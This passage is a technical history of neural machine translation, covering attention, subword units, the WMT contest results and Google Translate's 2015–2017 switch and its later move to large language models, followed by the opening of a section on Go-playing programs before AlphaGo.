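Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio solved the problem in September 2014 with attention. Jean, Firat and colleagues (2015), in *Montreal Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT’15*, set out the procedure. The encoder reads the sentence in both directions and keeps a separate list of numbers, hⱼ, for every source word. Before writing word i, the decoder compares its current state sᵢ₋₁ with each hⱼ and gives each a score:

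eᵢⱼ = vᵀ tanh(W sᵢ₋₁ + U hⱼ)

The program learns v, W and U along with everything else. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the lists:

αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)  and  cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

If three source words score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11, so the average cᵢ consists mostly of the first word's list. The decoder uses cᵢ to choose the next word, updates its state, and repeats the process. In an example from Stahlberg's survey, a network translating "history is a great teacher" into German gives most weight to "is" as it writes "ist". The network learned which words correspond without being given word alignments, because this improved its translations.

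### Rare words and one-sided text

Limited vocabulary remained a practical weakness. Most systems could write only 30,000 to 80,000 words, because a network needs an output for each word and normalising the probabilities over hundreds of thousands of words takes too long. They wrote an "unknown" symbol for the rest. Jean and colleagues raised the limit to as many as 500,000 words by training on a changing subset of the vocabulary. They replaced each remaining unknown with the source word that had received the most attention, or with a dictionary translation of it.

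*Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2016) describes a neater solution from a group at the University of Edinburgh. Their program splits every word into letters, merges the most common adjacent pair into one symbol, and repeats the merging step 89,500 times. Frequent words end up as single symbols and rare ones as a few pieces. A network whose training data lacked the German word "choreographiertes" could therefore process it as three pieces and translate it as "choreographed", while a phrase-based system copied the German word unchanged.

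The other weakness was that networks learned only from parallel text. Phrase-based systems had always used much larger amounts of text in the target language through their language models, and the Edinburgh team let networks use it too. To improve an English-to-Romanian system, the team translated Romanian news articles into English with a Romanian-to-English network and added the results to the training data as if they were real sentence pairs, a method called back-translation. The machine-made English was clumsy, but it served only as input, and the network learned to write from genuine Romanian. A single graphics card translated about 200,000 sentences a day, so the ten million sentences the team made for Czech to English would have taken one card 50 days.

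These additions raised Edinburgh's BLEU scores by 4.3 to 11.2 points over its own baseline, a plain network with attention and subword units. Those gains don't measure a lead over the older phrase-based method, so the next table compares the baseline with the best phrase-based entries to the 2016 contest. *A Multifaceted Evaluation of Neural versus Phrase-Based Machine Translation for 9 Language Directions* (Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena, 2017) collected these entries.

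| Direction, 2016 test | Edinburgh's neural baseline | Edinburgh's contest entry | Best phrase-based entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 20.9 | 25.9 | 23.7 |
| Czech to English | 25.3 | 31.4 | 30.4 |
| German to English | 28.5 | 38.7 | 35.2 |
| English to Romanian | 19.2 | 28.9 | 27.4 |
| Romanian to English | 22.7 | 34.1 | 35.4 |
| English to Russian | 20.3 | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| Russian to English | 22.5 | 28.2 | 29.3 |

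The baseline scores come from Edinburgh's paper and the others from the contest's scoring, and the two can differ by up to about a point. Even so, the baseline trailed the best phrase-based system in all seven translation directions, so attention alone would not have won the contest. Back-translation made up much of the difference, adding about three to five points in the Czech, Romanian and Russian tests. For Romanian, which had only 600,000 parallel sentences, dropout added another four to five points.

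### The annual contest

The contest, known as WMT, was a workshop until 2015 and a conference from 2016. Its organisers gave each team the same newspaper articles to translate. Researchers from the competing groups then ranked up to five anonymous translations of a sentence at a time, which produced 569,287 pairwise comparisons in 2016. The organisers resampled the comparisons 1,000 times and treated systems whose ranges of positions overlapped as tied.

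Human judgement matters here because BLEU favours some kinds of system over others. It measures overlap with one reference translation, and rule-based systems score much lower on it than human ratings would predict.

According to Koehn, one pure neural system entered in 2015 and lost to systems of the older kind, a neural system won in almost all language pairs in 2016, and almost all entries were neural in 2017. The organisers' reports, which Koehn co-wrote, support the overall trend he describes but not every detail.

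*Findings of the 2015 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) covers 68 systems that 24 institutions submitted in September 2015 for ten translation directions. Montreal entered the only purely neural system, in five directions. It tied for first in English to German, came third or fourth in the two Czech directions, and did worse from German and Finnish into English. Its English-to-German network had trained on only the previous year's data. The tie makes September 2015 a reasonable date for the first competitive neural result in translation.

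A stronger result followed within months, at a smaller contest on translating talks in late 2015. A neural system by Minh-Thang Luong and Christopher Manning of Stanford beat a range of phrase-based systems by 5.3 BLEU points in English-to-German translation. Tuning can't explain a margin that wide, but the result covered only one language pair.

The main contest followed in August 2016, with 102 systems from 24 institutions competing in 12 translation directions. In the rankings in *Findings of the 2016 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT16)* (Bojar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2016), a neural system ranked first alone in four directions, English to and from Czech and German, and tied for first in another four. Of the remaining four, Finnish to English and Turkish to English had no neural entry, and the neural entry for English to Turkish did very badly. A rule-based system from the Russian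 company PROMT won English to Russian, as it had in 2015.

Neural entries were still a minority. Judging by names and descriptions, 14 of the 102 entries were purely neural, eight of them Edinburgh's, and the counts in Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena imply about two more. Most entrants were refining phrase-based systems, often ones that included a neural language model. Edinburgh itself submitted neural, phrase-based and syntax-based systems. From English to German, its neural system came first, its syntax-based system third, and its phrase-based system 13th or 14th of 15.

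August 2016 is the best date for the decisive result, because neural systems won in several languages and human judges confirmed the win. By September 2017, according to Koehn, one of the organisers, nearly every WMT entry was neural. That was his impression rather than a count, and at least one team still built phrase-based and syntax-based systems for Chinese that year, though both lost to its neural systems in its own tests. The neural share of entries rose from about one in six to nearly all in 13 months, closely matching what happened in the ImageNet contest between 2012 and 2013.

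Universities could buy nearly all the equipment they needed to switch to neural networks, and Edinburgh released its code, training scripts and trained models. The same tools helped companies, including Google, which had begun moving its translation service to neural networks before the 2017 contest.

### What the networks did better, and worse

Toral and Sánchez-Cartagena compared the best neural and the best phrase-based entries of 2016 in nine translation directions. The neural entry had the higher BLEU score in every direction except Romanian to English and Russian to English. Its lead was largest in translation from English into other languages, which need more varied word endings. The two methods produced markedly different translations, and the neural ones were more fluent.

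The study measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a separate neural language model assigns a translation a higher probability. Neural translations scored about 10% lower on average. A neural language model might favour neural translations, but people who rated fluency for the 2016 contest also judged them more fluent, at least for translations into English. Neural word order was closer to the reference translation in five language directions, further from it in one, and about the same in three.

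Neural systems could produce fluent translations that were wrong. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, tested systems on different kinds of text from those they were trained on. A network trained only on translations of the Koran translated the German for "Look around you" as "Take heed of your own souls." In such tests, phrase-based systems tended to leave German words untranslated, which at least made the failure visible. Networks also dropped more words and did worse than phrase-based systems on sentences longer than about 60 subword pieces, so attention had not fully solved the problem of long sentences, which it was designed for.

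### How much text a network needed

The most serious objection to neural translation in 2017 was that it needed more parallel text than existed for most languages. Koehn and Knowles trained English-to-Spanish systems on amounts of text ranging from 1/1,024 of a 386-million-word collection to all of it.

| Parallel text, English words | Phrase-based BLEU | Neural BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
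| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

The neural system overtook the phrase-based one at about 15 million words of training data. When trained on the smallest portion, it translated a headline about a Republican strategy against Obama's re-election into fluent Spanish about a coordinating body for the announcement of self-determination. A phrase-based system with an added two-billion-word language model stayed ahead for longer and reached 30.4 on the full data. *Neural machine translation for low-resource languages* (Östling and Tiedemann, 2017) reported a similar result. Its modified network gave acceptable translations after training on 70,000 words, where an ordinary network failed completely, but phrase-based systems were still better.

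Two years later Sennrich and Zhang (2019), in *Revisiting Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, argued that the earlier comparisons had used settings chosen for large collections of text. They trained German-to-English systems on between 100,000 and 3.2 million words of talks. At 100,000 words, a network with the usual settings scored 0.0 and the phrase-based system scored 15.9. General improvements in design and training raised the network's score to 7.2. Cutting the number of subword symbols from 14,000 to 2,000 raised it to 12.1, because a small collection contains too few examples of each long symbol. Randomly dropping whole words and a larger share of units during training raised it to 15.9, and further tuning raised it to 16.6.

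Sennrich and Zhang's tuned network beat the phrase-based system at every training-set size they tried, so any crossover had moved from about 15 million words to below 100,000. They put the earlier threshold at more than 100 million words, perhaps because they were thinking of the comparison with the larger language model. The tuned network also won on a Korean collection of 2.3 million words, scoring 10.4 against the phrase-based system's 6.6.

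A BLEU score of 16 means poor translation, so the neural system's lead at 100,000 words matters little to a user. Sennrich and Zhang also gave the phrase-based system no extra text for its language model, though such text had long been its advantage when parallel text was scarce. They reply that networks can now use extra text as well. Their finding still changes the explanation for neural translation's slow start in smaller languages. Most of the techniques they used were in print by 2017, so much of the shortfall came from settings that nobody had adjusted. Phrase-based translation stayed in use for these languages longer than the networks' need for data justified.

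### The second replacement: large language models

Neural translation systems in turn lost their lead to large language models, which are networks trained to continue text of every kind. These models translate when a user asks, often with a few examples in the prompt. They do not need a training collection of sentence pairs, though the web text they learn from contains some.

The organisers of WMT added OpenAI's GPT-4 to the 2023 contest themselves, and it ranked at or near the top in several directions, mainly into English. Their report that year was subtitled "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet". In 2024 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first in most of the language pairs evaluated by human judges, and the subtitle became "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". By the criteria used to date the first replacement, the first competitive result came in 2023 and the decisive one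 in 2024, again about a year apart.

The date by which most research had changed methods is harder to determine, because the line between dedicated translation models and large language models blurred. Some teams took an openly available language model and trained it further on translations. The translation company Unbabel, for example, built its Tower models this way from Meta's Llama. Large language models also use attention, the mechanism that Bahdanau and colleagues had devised for translation. A translation group that changed methods in 2024 could therefore keep much of its software, test sets and expertise, unlike a group that changed in 2016 after ten years of work on phrase tables.

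## Google Translate's switch, 2015 to 2017

Google started building a neural replacement for its translation service in September 2015, the same month a neural system first tied for first place at WMT. The replacement went live for one language pair a year later and covered nearly every language by August 2017. Google's system had to serve more than a billion users a month in 103 languages, while contest entries needed to handle only a few languages and could take any amount of time to translate a sentence.

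### From one language pair to 97 languages

Google Translate had used phrase-based translation since its launch in 2006. Google researchers got good results from a neural system on public English-to-French data in 2014. The phrase-based system that served users was harder to beat, because Google's own collections of parallel text were 100 to 1,000 times larger than the public ones. In *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, the post that announced the switch, Le and Schuster (2016) recall that neural translation was at first neither fast nor accurate enough for a product.

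The dates below come from a talk by Mike Schuster of the Google Brain research team, *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (2017).

| Date | Step | Languages switched so far |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Project starts | 0 |
| February 2016 | First results on Google's own data | 0 |
| September 2016 | Chinese to English launches | One direction only |
| November 2016 | Eight languages launch, to and from English | 8 |
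| March 2017 | Hindi, Russian, Vietnamese, Thai, Polish, Arabic and Hebrew | 15 |
| April 2017 | 26 more, including 16 European and eight Indian languages | 41 |
| June 2017 | 36 more | 77 |
| August 2017 | 20 more | 97 |

The team had expected the launch to take three years, but it took 13.5 months. Counted from September 2015, that period ends in mid-November 2016, so the figure must refer to the launch of eight languages. The first deployment, from Chinese to English, came after 12 months.

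In its first deployment, from 27 September 2016, the new system handled every Chinese-to-English request on the web and mobile apps. Chinese to English was one of more than 10,000 language pairs on offer. It accounted for about 18 million translations a day, less than 2% of the more than one billion a day that Google was handling by 2017.

Even for a single language, the switch reached different Google products at different times. When Google announced neural translation for Hindi, Russian and Vietnamese in March 2017, it planned to add it to its search engine, website and apps first and to automatic page translation in Chrome later, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google translate is now able to translate even more languages* (2017). The dates in the table therefore mark when each group of languages began to switch.

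### Rare words

Wu, Schuster and colleagues write in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) that neural translation lagged behind the best phrase-based services because the networks were slow to train and run, handled rare words badly, and sometimes left part of a sentence untranslated.

Rare words were a serious problem for Google because its text contained about 100 million different words. The team split words into smaller units called wordpieces, much as Edinburgh did at WMT. A Google speech group had developed the method for Japanese and Korean voice search. A program chooses a fixed number of wordpieces, usually 32,000, that let it split the training text into as few pieces as possible.

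Wu and colleagues compared whole words, letters and wordpieces on a public English-to-French test. A network that worked in whole words scored 37.90 BLEU and took 0.22 seconds a sentence. One that worked letter by letter scored 38.01 but took 1.05 seconds, because it had to make many more predictions. One that used 32,000 wordpieces scored 38.95 and took 0.21 seconds.

Wordpieces mattered more for languages with many word endings. Schuster's figure for Russian to English rose from −0.08 to +0.46 once the team adopted wordpieces. These numbers appear to be differences in quality from the old phrase-based system, which would mean the neural system was slightly worse for Russian before the change.

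### Eight layers and a hundred graphics cards

Google's network is an encoder-decoder with attention, like the research systems, but much deeper. The encoder and the decoder each have eight layers of long short-term memory units, which are recurrent units that learn what information to retain or discard as they process a sequence. A network for one language pair has about 255 million weights, roughly four times as many as AlexNet.

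Simply stacking such layers worked well up to four, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. The team solved this with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output:

xₜⁱ = mₜⁱ + xₜⁱ⁻¹

At word t, layer i receives xₜⁱ⁻¹, computes mₜⁱ, and passes on their sum, xₜⁱ. The layer then only has to learn a correction to its input. During training, the error signal can travel back through the addition without shrinking at every layer.

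The team placed each layer on its own GPU. The second layer can start on the first word while the first layer reads the second word, so most of the GPUs work at the same time. A layer that reads the sentence in both directions has to finish before the next one can begin, so the engineers allowed only one such layer, at the bottom of the encoder.

Twelve copies of the network trained in parallel on eight GPUs each and updated one shared set of weights. The 96 GPUs were about fifty times as many as Krizhevsky had used for AlexNet. Training on the public English-to-French collection of 36 million sentence pairs took six days. Training on Google's own data took about a week and covered some 300 million sentence pairs, which for English to French was only 15% of what Google had.

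### From ten seconds to a fifth of a second

An early version of the system took ten seconds to translate a sentence. Two months later it took 0.2 seconds. Schuster credits better algorithms and hardware.

The decoder spends some of the time searching for a good translation. It keeps several partial translations, extends each of them, and drops the weakest, because choosing the most likely word at each step can lead to a poor sentence. Dropping unpromising candidates earlier made the search 30 to 40% faster on ordinary processors. The engineers also grouped up to 35 sentences of similar length and translated them together.

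The search also has to correct a bias. Every extra word multiplies a translation's probability by a number below one, so the search prefers short translations, including ones that skip part of the source. Wu and colleagues divide the logarithm of the probability by a term that grows with length and then add a coverage penalty:

cp = β · Σᵢ log( min( Σⱼ pᵢⱼ , 1 ) )

In this formula, pᵢⱼ is the attention the decoder gave source word i while writing word j. A source word with total attention of one or more adds no penalty. With β at 0.2, the value Google used, a word with total attention of only 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.46, enough for a complete translation to outscore a slightly more probable one that left the word out. Together, the two corrections raised the score on a development set from 30.3 to 31.4 BLEU.

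Reduced precision saved time on the arithmetic itself. A computer normally stores each weight as a 32-bit number. Google's engineers took each row of a weight matrix, found its largest absolute value s, and stored every weight w in the row as an 8-bit whole number:

q = round(127 · w / s)

If a row contains 0.5, −0.2 and 0.013, then s is 0.5 and the stored numbers are 127, −51 and 3. Turning the 3 back into a weight gives 0.0118 instead of 0.013. These small errors can build up in a recurrent network, which feeds its own results back in at every word. The team therefore limited the range of the running totals during training and stored them in 16 bits. The rounding had no measurable effect on BLEU.

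Chips that do only 8-bit multiplication can be much simpler than ordinary processors, and Google already had one. Jouppi, Young and colleagues (2017), in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, explain that the company had considered special chips since 2006 but always decided against them because it could use spare capacity in its data centres for free. In 2013, however, engineers estimated that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the new deep networks for speech recognition would force Google to double its data centres. The company designed, built and installed the Tensor Processing Unit, or TPU, in 15 months, and used it in its data centres from 2015.

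The TPU has a 256-by-256 grid of multipliers. The chip first loads the weights into the grid, then passes the data across it, so each number fetched from memory is used in many multiplications. The main reason for this design is that reading memory uses far more energy than multiplying. On Google's workloads, the chip ran networks 15 to 30 times faster than the GPUs and CPUs of the time.

The gain for translation was smaller. Wu and colleagues timed the same network on 6,003 sentences.

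| Hardware in one server | Time | Time per sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Two Intel processors | 1,322 seconds | 0.22 seconds |
| Same, with an Nvidia K80 GPU | 3,028 seconds | 0.50 seconds |
| Same, with one TPU | 384 seconds | 0.06 seconds |

The GPU was slowest because the search had to move data to and from it at every word. The TPU was 3.4 times as fast as the CPUs, so it can account for only part of a fifty-fold speedup, unless the ten-second version ran on much slower equipment. Most of the rest presumably came from software.

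The TPU's larger contribution was probably to cut costs. Users were translating about 140 billion words a day in 2017. At 20 words a sentence and the speeds above, that would keep about 18,000 servers running day and night without TPUs, or about 5,000 with one TPU each. This is a rough estimate, and peak traffic would need more, but the saving is large enough to affect whether a company switches a free service to neural translation. Both the TPU and wordpieces came out of Google's work on speech, so the translation team benefited from deep learning's earlier takeover of that field.

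### What the 60% measured

Google reported that the new system cut translation errors by 60%, a figure based on people's ratings of translations rather than a count of errors. For each of six language directions, the team took 500 random sentences from Wikipedia and news sites and showed people fluent in both languages the old translation, the neural one and a human one side by side. The raters scored each from 0, for complete nonsense, to 6, for a perfect translation. A 4 meant that the translation kept most of the meaning but might have grammatical mistakes.

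| Direction | Phrase-based | Neural | Human | Gain | Share of gap to human closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Spanish | 4.89 | 5.43 | 5.50 | 0.54 | 87% |
| English to French | 4.93 | 5.30 | 5.50 | 0.36 | 64% |
| English to Chinese | 4.04 | 4.59 | 4.99 | 0.56 | 58% |
| Spanish to English | 4.87 | 5.19 | 5.37 | 0.32 | 63% |
| French to English | 5.05 | 5.34 | 5.40 | 0.30 | 83% |
| Chinese to English | 3.69 | 4.26 | 4.64 | 0.57 | 60% |

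The claim comes from the percentages in the last column, which show how much of the gap in scores between the old system and the human translations the new system closed. English to Chinese had the lowest percentage, at 58%. French to English gained the fewest points, 0.30, but still closed 83% of the gap because the old system had already scored close to the human translations. Chinese to English, the first pair to launch, gained the most points but had one of the lowest percentages.

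The human translations scored only 4.6 to 5.5 out of 6, which makes the gap smaller and the improvement look larger. The neural system closed between a quarter and a half of the gap between the old system's scores and a perfect 6. The raters also saw isolated, fairly simple sentences, and Wu and colleagues concede that raters did not always understand a sentence well enough to judge it. The result does not depend on Google's choice of baseline, however, because the neural system also closed 62% of the gap when compared with a phrase-based system from outside Google on a public English-to-French test.

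The gains were easily large enough to launch. Schuster counts a change of 0.1 points as significant, and reports gains of 0.6 to 1.5 points for Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish into English. Some were as big as the previous ten years of improvements combined. The slides compare how the two systems translated the opening of Ernest Hemingway's *The Snows of Kilimanjaro* from Japanese into English. The old system produced "Whether the leopard had what the demand at that altitude", and the new one "No one can explain what the leopard was seeking at that altitude."

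The ratings also led Google to leave one technique out of the product. Extra training aimed directly at BLEU raised the score on the public English-to-French test from 40.35 to 41.16, but raters scored the translations 4.44 with it and 4.46 without it.

### One model for many languages

Training a model for one language pair took about a week on about 100 GPUs. Google supported about 100 languages, so even translating only to and from English required more than 200 models. Training them one after another on a single cluster of that size would have taken about four years.

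*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes a simple way to translate between several languages with one network. The team put a marker at the start of each source sentence to name the target language, mixed sentence pairs from several languages, and trained one ordinary network on the mixture. All the languages share the same weights and wordpieces. The input has no label for the source language, so the network infers it from the sentence. The team first tried this in February 2016, and by November Google was using it in Google Translate.

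Sharing a network reduced computing but lowered translation quality somewhat. A single network of 255 million weights, trained on 12 language directions, did the work of 12 separate networks totaling three billion weights and needed about a twelfth of the computing. Its BLEU scores were 5.6% lower on average, but enlarging it to 650 million weights reduced the loss to 2.5%. At 12 directions per network, 200 directions would need about 17 networks. Johnson and colleagues report training times of up to three weeks per network, so one cluster could train all 17 in a year.

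Languages with little parallel text could gain from sharing a network with other languages, because the network applied what it had learned from them. The April 2017 batch included eight Indian languages, which suggests that Google was training related languages together.

The shared network could also translate between language pairs that were not in its training data, which Johnson and colleagues call zero-shot translation. They trained one network on English paired with Portuguese and English paired with Spanish, then used it to translate Portuguese into Spanish.

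| Portuguese to Spanish | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Phrase-based, by way of English | 28.99 |
| Neural, by way of English | 30.91 |
| Shared network, no Portuguese-Spanish examples | 24.75 |
| Same, after a little training on such examples | 31.77 |
| Separate network trained on all the Portuguese-Spanish text | 31.50 |

Without paired examples of the two languages, the shared network did worse than the old method, so zero-shot translation was not yet good enough to replace existing methods. For Spanish to Japanese, two unrelated languages, it scored half as high as translating through English. Training it on a tenth as much paired text as the separate network used raised its Portuguese-Spanish score to the best in the table. That is useful because far more translated text exists to or from English than between two other languages.

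### The failures Google admitted

The new system made mistakes that the old one seldom made. Le and Schuster warned at the launch that it could drop words and mistranslate names and rare terms. They also warned that it translated each sentence alone, so it could miss meaning that depended on the rest of the page.

Schuster's list a year later is more specific:

- It sometimes stopped early and left out the end of a sentence.
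- It changed numbers, and turned "5 days ago" into the Korean for six days ago, although on average it handled numbers much better than the old system.
- It failed on short, rare queries, such as "deoxyribonucleic acid" into Japanese, that a dictionary would get right.
- It garbled the spelling of unfamiliar names in other scripts.
- It produced unrelated text. Given "xxx", it wrote the Chinese for "Oxford dictionary", and many translations of news began with the word "Reuters".

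The last item probably reflects the training text, in which news stories often open with an agency's name. Google switched anyway because the average translation was much better, and users seem to have agreed. Daily translations between English and Korean on Android rose by 75% in six months, though part of that could be ordinary growth.

### Other providers

The translation company Systran published its approach in October 2016, a month after Google's first launch, in *SYSTRAN's Pure Neural Machine Translation Systems* (Crego, Kim and colleagues, 2016). It released online demonstrations for 12 languages in 32 pairs, built on free software from Harvard. Unlike Google, which used the same method for every language, Systran ran hundreds of experiments to find settings for each language and kept parts of its older systems. One such part replaced numbers and names with placeholders before translation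 and restored them afterwards.

Placeholders help prevent numbers from changing in translation, a problem Google had, but they need rules for converting those numbers between languages. Korean counts large sums in units of a hundred million, so "25 billion" becomes 250 of those units, and copying the 25 unchanged would make the sum ten times too small.

Baidu, the Chinese search company, had moved earlier than either. By its own account, it put neural translation into its online service in May 2015, four months before the first competitive neural result at WMT. WMT did not test Chinese until 2017, so the contest could not have shown whether neural translation was already good enough for Baidu's main language pair.

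Microsoft switched the languages of its speech translation service to neural translation in November 2016. In August 2017 Facebook announced that it had moved entirely to neural translation, with more than 2,000 language directions and 4.5 billion translations a day. DeepL, a new service from the company behind the online dictionary Linguee, opened the same month with no older system to replace. In November 2017 the European Commission replaced the statistical system it had run since 2013 with eTranslation, which used neural engines.

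| Provider | Step | Months after the decisive result at WMT, August 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | First neural service, May 2015 | 15 before |
| Google | Chinese to English, September 2016 | 1 |
| Systran | Online demonstrations, October 2016 | 2 |
| Microsoft | Speech languages, November 2016 | 3 |
| Facebook | All languages, August 2017 | 12 |
| DeepL | Launch, August 2017 | 12 |
| European Commission | eTranslation, November 2017 | 15 |

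When the 2016 WMT results came out, Google's engineers had been at work for 11 months and Baidu's product was more than a year old. The wait between a decisive result and a product was ten to twelve months in speech recognition and seven in photo search, but it almost disappeared in translation because product teams and contest entrants were developing the same method at the same time. Google's first deployment came a year after the first competitive result, and that lag is a better measure of how long the engineering took.

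### The languages left behind

By August 2017, five or six of Google Translate's 103 languages still used the old phrase-based system, depending on whether the 97 already moved included English. In the abstract for a 2018 talk, *Learning from the move to neural machine translation at Google*, Schuster describes the phrase-based system as replaced. If no exceptions remained, full replacement came sometime between late 2017 and the end of 2018.

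Many more languages were missing from the service altogether. According to Google Research, more than 7,000 languages are spoken in the world, and only a few are well represented online. After four years without adding any languages, Google added five in February 2020, including Kinyarwanda, Tatar and Uyghur.

Google used a different method for the 24 languages it added in May 2022. It had little or no parallel text for them, so its researchers trained a large shared network on translations in other languages and on untranslated text in the new ones. The network learned how to translate from the translations and how the new languages work from the untranslated text. In June 2024 Google added 110 more languages with the help of PaLM 2, a large language model, which brought the total to 243. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a United Nations summit that September that the company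 was working toward 1,000 languages, according to UN DESA's *Mind your language*.

Google Translate's 97th neural language came 11 months after the first launch, but adding new languages took much longer. Google could move an existing language to the new method by retraining on text it already had, but for a new one it first needed a way to learn with almost no translated text.

### What runs the service in 2026

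Large language models have begun to replace the neural translation systems in turn. By August 2025, Google was using its Gemini models for live conversations in Translate (Sheets, 2025, *New AI-powered live translation and language learning tools in Google Translate*). On 12 December 2025 it brought Gemini to text translation, starting in the United States and India with English and nearly 20 other languages. That was about a year after a large language model's decisive result at WMT in 2024, though PaLM 2 had already helped add languages before then.

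The older networks are still in use. The app defaults to an "Advanced" model, which covers only some languages, and users can choose a "Fast" one instead, according to 9to5Google's *Google Translate adding model picker for ‘Advanced’ or ‘Fast’ translations*. Ishii (2026) reported in *日本！Gemini統合「Google 翻訳」展開拡大【Android】* that the Gemini version reached Android users in Japan only in September 2026, with a "Classic" setting beside it. For businesses that pay for Google's translation software, Google Cloud's *Google translation offerings* still lists neural machine translation as the standard model and a translation-trained large language model as the advanced one.

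Scale is probably one reason for this. Google Translate handles about a trillion words a month in some 250 languages, according to PPC Land's *Google Translate turns 20*, and larger models cost more to run.

Speech translation has changed faster than text translation. In June 2026 Google began offering Gemini 3.5 Live Translate worldwide in more than 70 languages (Google, *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*). Its Gemini 4 successor began replacing it on 2 December. GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) reports that in Google's tests the new model starts speaking after 1.83 seconds, down from 3.20, but that its later words lag further behind the speaker's on average than the old model's did.

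## Go: from move prediction in 2014 to AlphaGo and its imitators

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, could use 176 GPUs for a single game of Go, while Google's translation team had to keep costs low enough to serve a billion people. In December 2014 DeepMind's researchers helped to show that a deep network could pick good moves, and ten months later their program AlphaGo beat a professional player. By 2017 most strong rival programs had adopted networks too. AlphaGo and its rivals combined the networks with the older tree search, much as speech recognition systems had combined networks with the hidden Markov model.

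### Why Go was hard for computers

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a 19 by 19 grid, and stones don't move once placed. A player captures a group of stones by surrounding it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

A program that explores possible continuations soon has too many to consider. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game for Go, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. Multiplying out the choices works out to roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games of Go and 10¹²³ of chess.

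Chess programs look some moves ahead, then estimate who is winning, largely by counting pieces. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, explain that this fails in Go because the number of stones on the board is a poor guide to the winner, and nobody had found good rules for judging a position. A single extra stone can decide whether a large group lives or dies, so two nearly identical boards can have opposite winners. Many researchers had concluded that no program could learn to judge Go positions directly.

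### Monte Carlo tree search

From 2006, programs got around the problem with Monte Carlo tree search. To judge a position, the program plays it out to the end many times with fast, partly random moves and counts the wins. These quick games are called rollouts. The program repeats four steps thousands of times before each move:

1. It starts from the current position and follows moves it has already tried, choosing those with good results or few trials.
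2. When it reaches a position it has not yet stored, it adds that position to the tree.
3. It plays a rollout from there to the end of the game.
4. It records the winner at every position along the path.

Suppose Black has won 60 of 100 rollouts after one move and 45 of 100 after another. The program will use most of its next rollouts on the first move, but it will occasionally try the second in case the early results were bad luck. As the number of rollouts grows, the search concentrates on the better moves and its estimates become more accurate.

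The method brought programs to a strong amateur level. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then continue upwards from 1 dan, and professionals have a separate dan scale. By 2015 the best commercial programs, Crazy Stone and Zen, had reached 6 dan on KGS, an online Go server, but they were still far behind professionals. In 2012 Zen beat the former champion Takemiya Masaki with a head start of four stones, and in March 2016 it beat another former champion, Kobayashi Koichi, with a head start of three.

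Most of the progress came from giving the search more knowledge of Go, which steered it towards plausible moves. Crazy Stone collected common patterns of stones from expert games and combined them in a formula that correctly predicted an expert's next move 35% of the time. Specialists widely believed that a lack of such knowledge was the main bottleneck.

### Two papers in December 2014

A Go board resembles a small picture, and researchers had been training convolutional networks on the game since 1994. In 2008 Sutskever, who later co-created AlexNet, and Vinod Nair used a network with one hidden layer to predict expert moves. It was right 34.6% of the time, about as often as the patterns used by the Go program Crazy Stone, but was too weak to play a reasonable game.

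Clark and Storkey, at the University of Edinburgh, trained two eight-layer networks, one on 81,000 professional games and the other on 86,000 games by strong amateurs. Reflecting a Go board does not change the game, so they forced the networks' filters to be symmetrical, which cut the number of weights to about an eighth. Training on every reflected copy of the data would have taken almost a month on their GPU, while the symmetrical network took four days.

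The networks predicted 41.1% of the professionals' moves and 44.4% of the amateurs', both about four percentage points better than earlier methods. Clark and Storkey left previous moves out of the input, although including them improves prediction, because they feared a network might simply learn to play near the last move, which works badly against an opponent who has just made a mistake. Their networks won 85 to 91% of games against GNU Go, an older program that did not use Monte Carlo search, and 12 to 14% against Fuego, which did.

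The other paper, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014), came from Chris Maddison at Toronto and colleagues at Google, including Sutskever. They trained a 12-layer network on 27.4 million positions, using 50 GPUs. It predicted 55% of expert moves, while Aja Huang, a member of the team and a 6 dan amateur, predicted 52% on a sample of the same positions. The network then played complete games without looking ahead.

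| Opponent | Rollouts per move | Games the network won |
|---|---|---|
| GNU Go | None | 97.2% |
| MoGo | 100,000 | 45.9% |
| Pachi | 10,000 | 47.4% |
| Pachi | 100,000 | 11.0% |
| Fuego | 10,000 | 23.3% |
| Fuego | 100,000 | 12.5% |

Network size made a large difference. A three-layer network with 16 filters per layer predicted 37.5% of moves and won only 3.4% of its games against GNU Go. Earlier small networks and pattern formulas had roughly the same accuracy, so researchers had some reason to believe that predicting moves would never produce a strong player. The 12-layer network did almost as well on new positions as on its training data, a sign that a bigger network would do better still.

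The first competitive result therefore dates from December 2014, with some reservations. The network roughly matched Pachi, one of the best free programs, only when Pachi was limited to a tenth of its full search, and Maddison and colleagues did not test the network against Crazy Stone or Zen.

### AlphaGo's networks

AlphaGo added a way to judge positions. Its training had three main stages, which Silver and colleagues describe in order.

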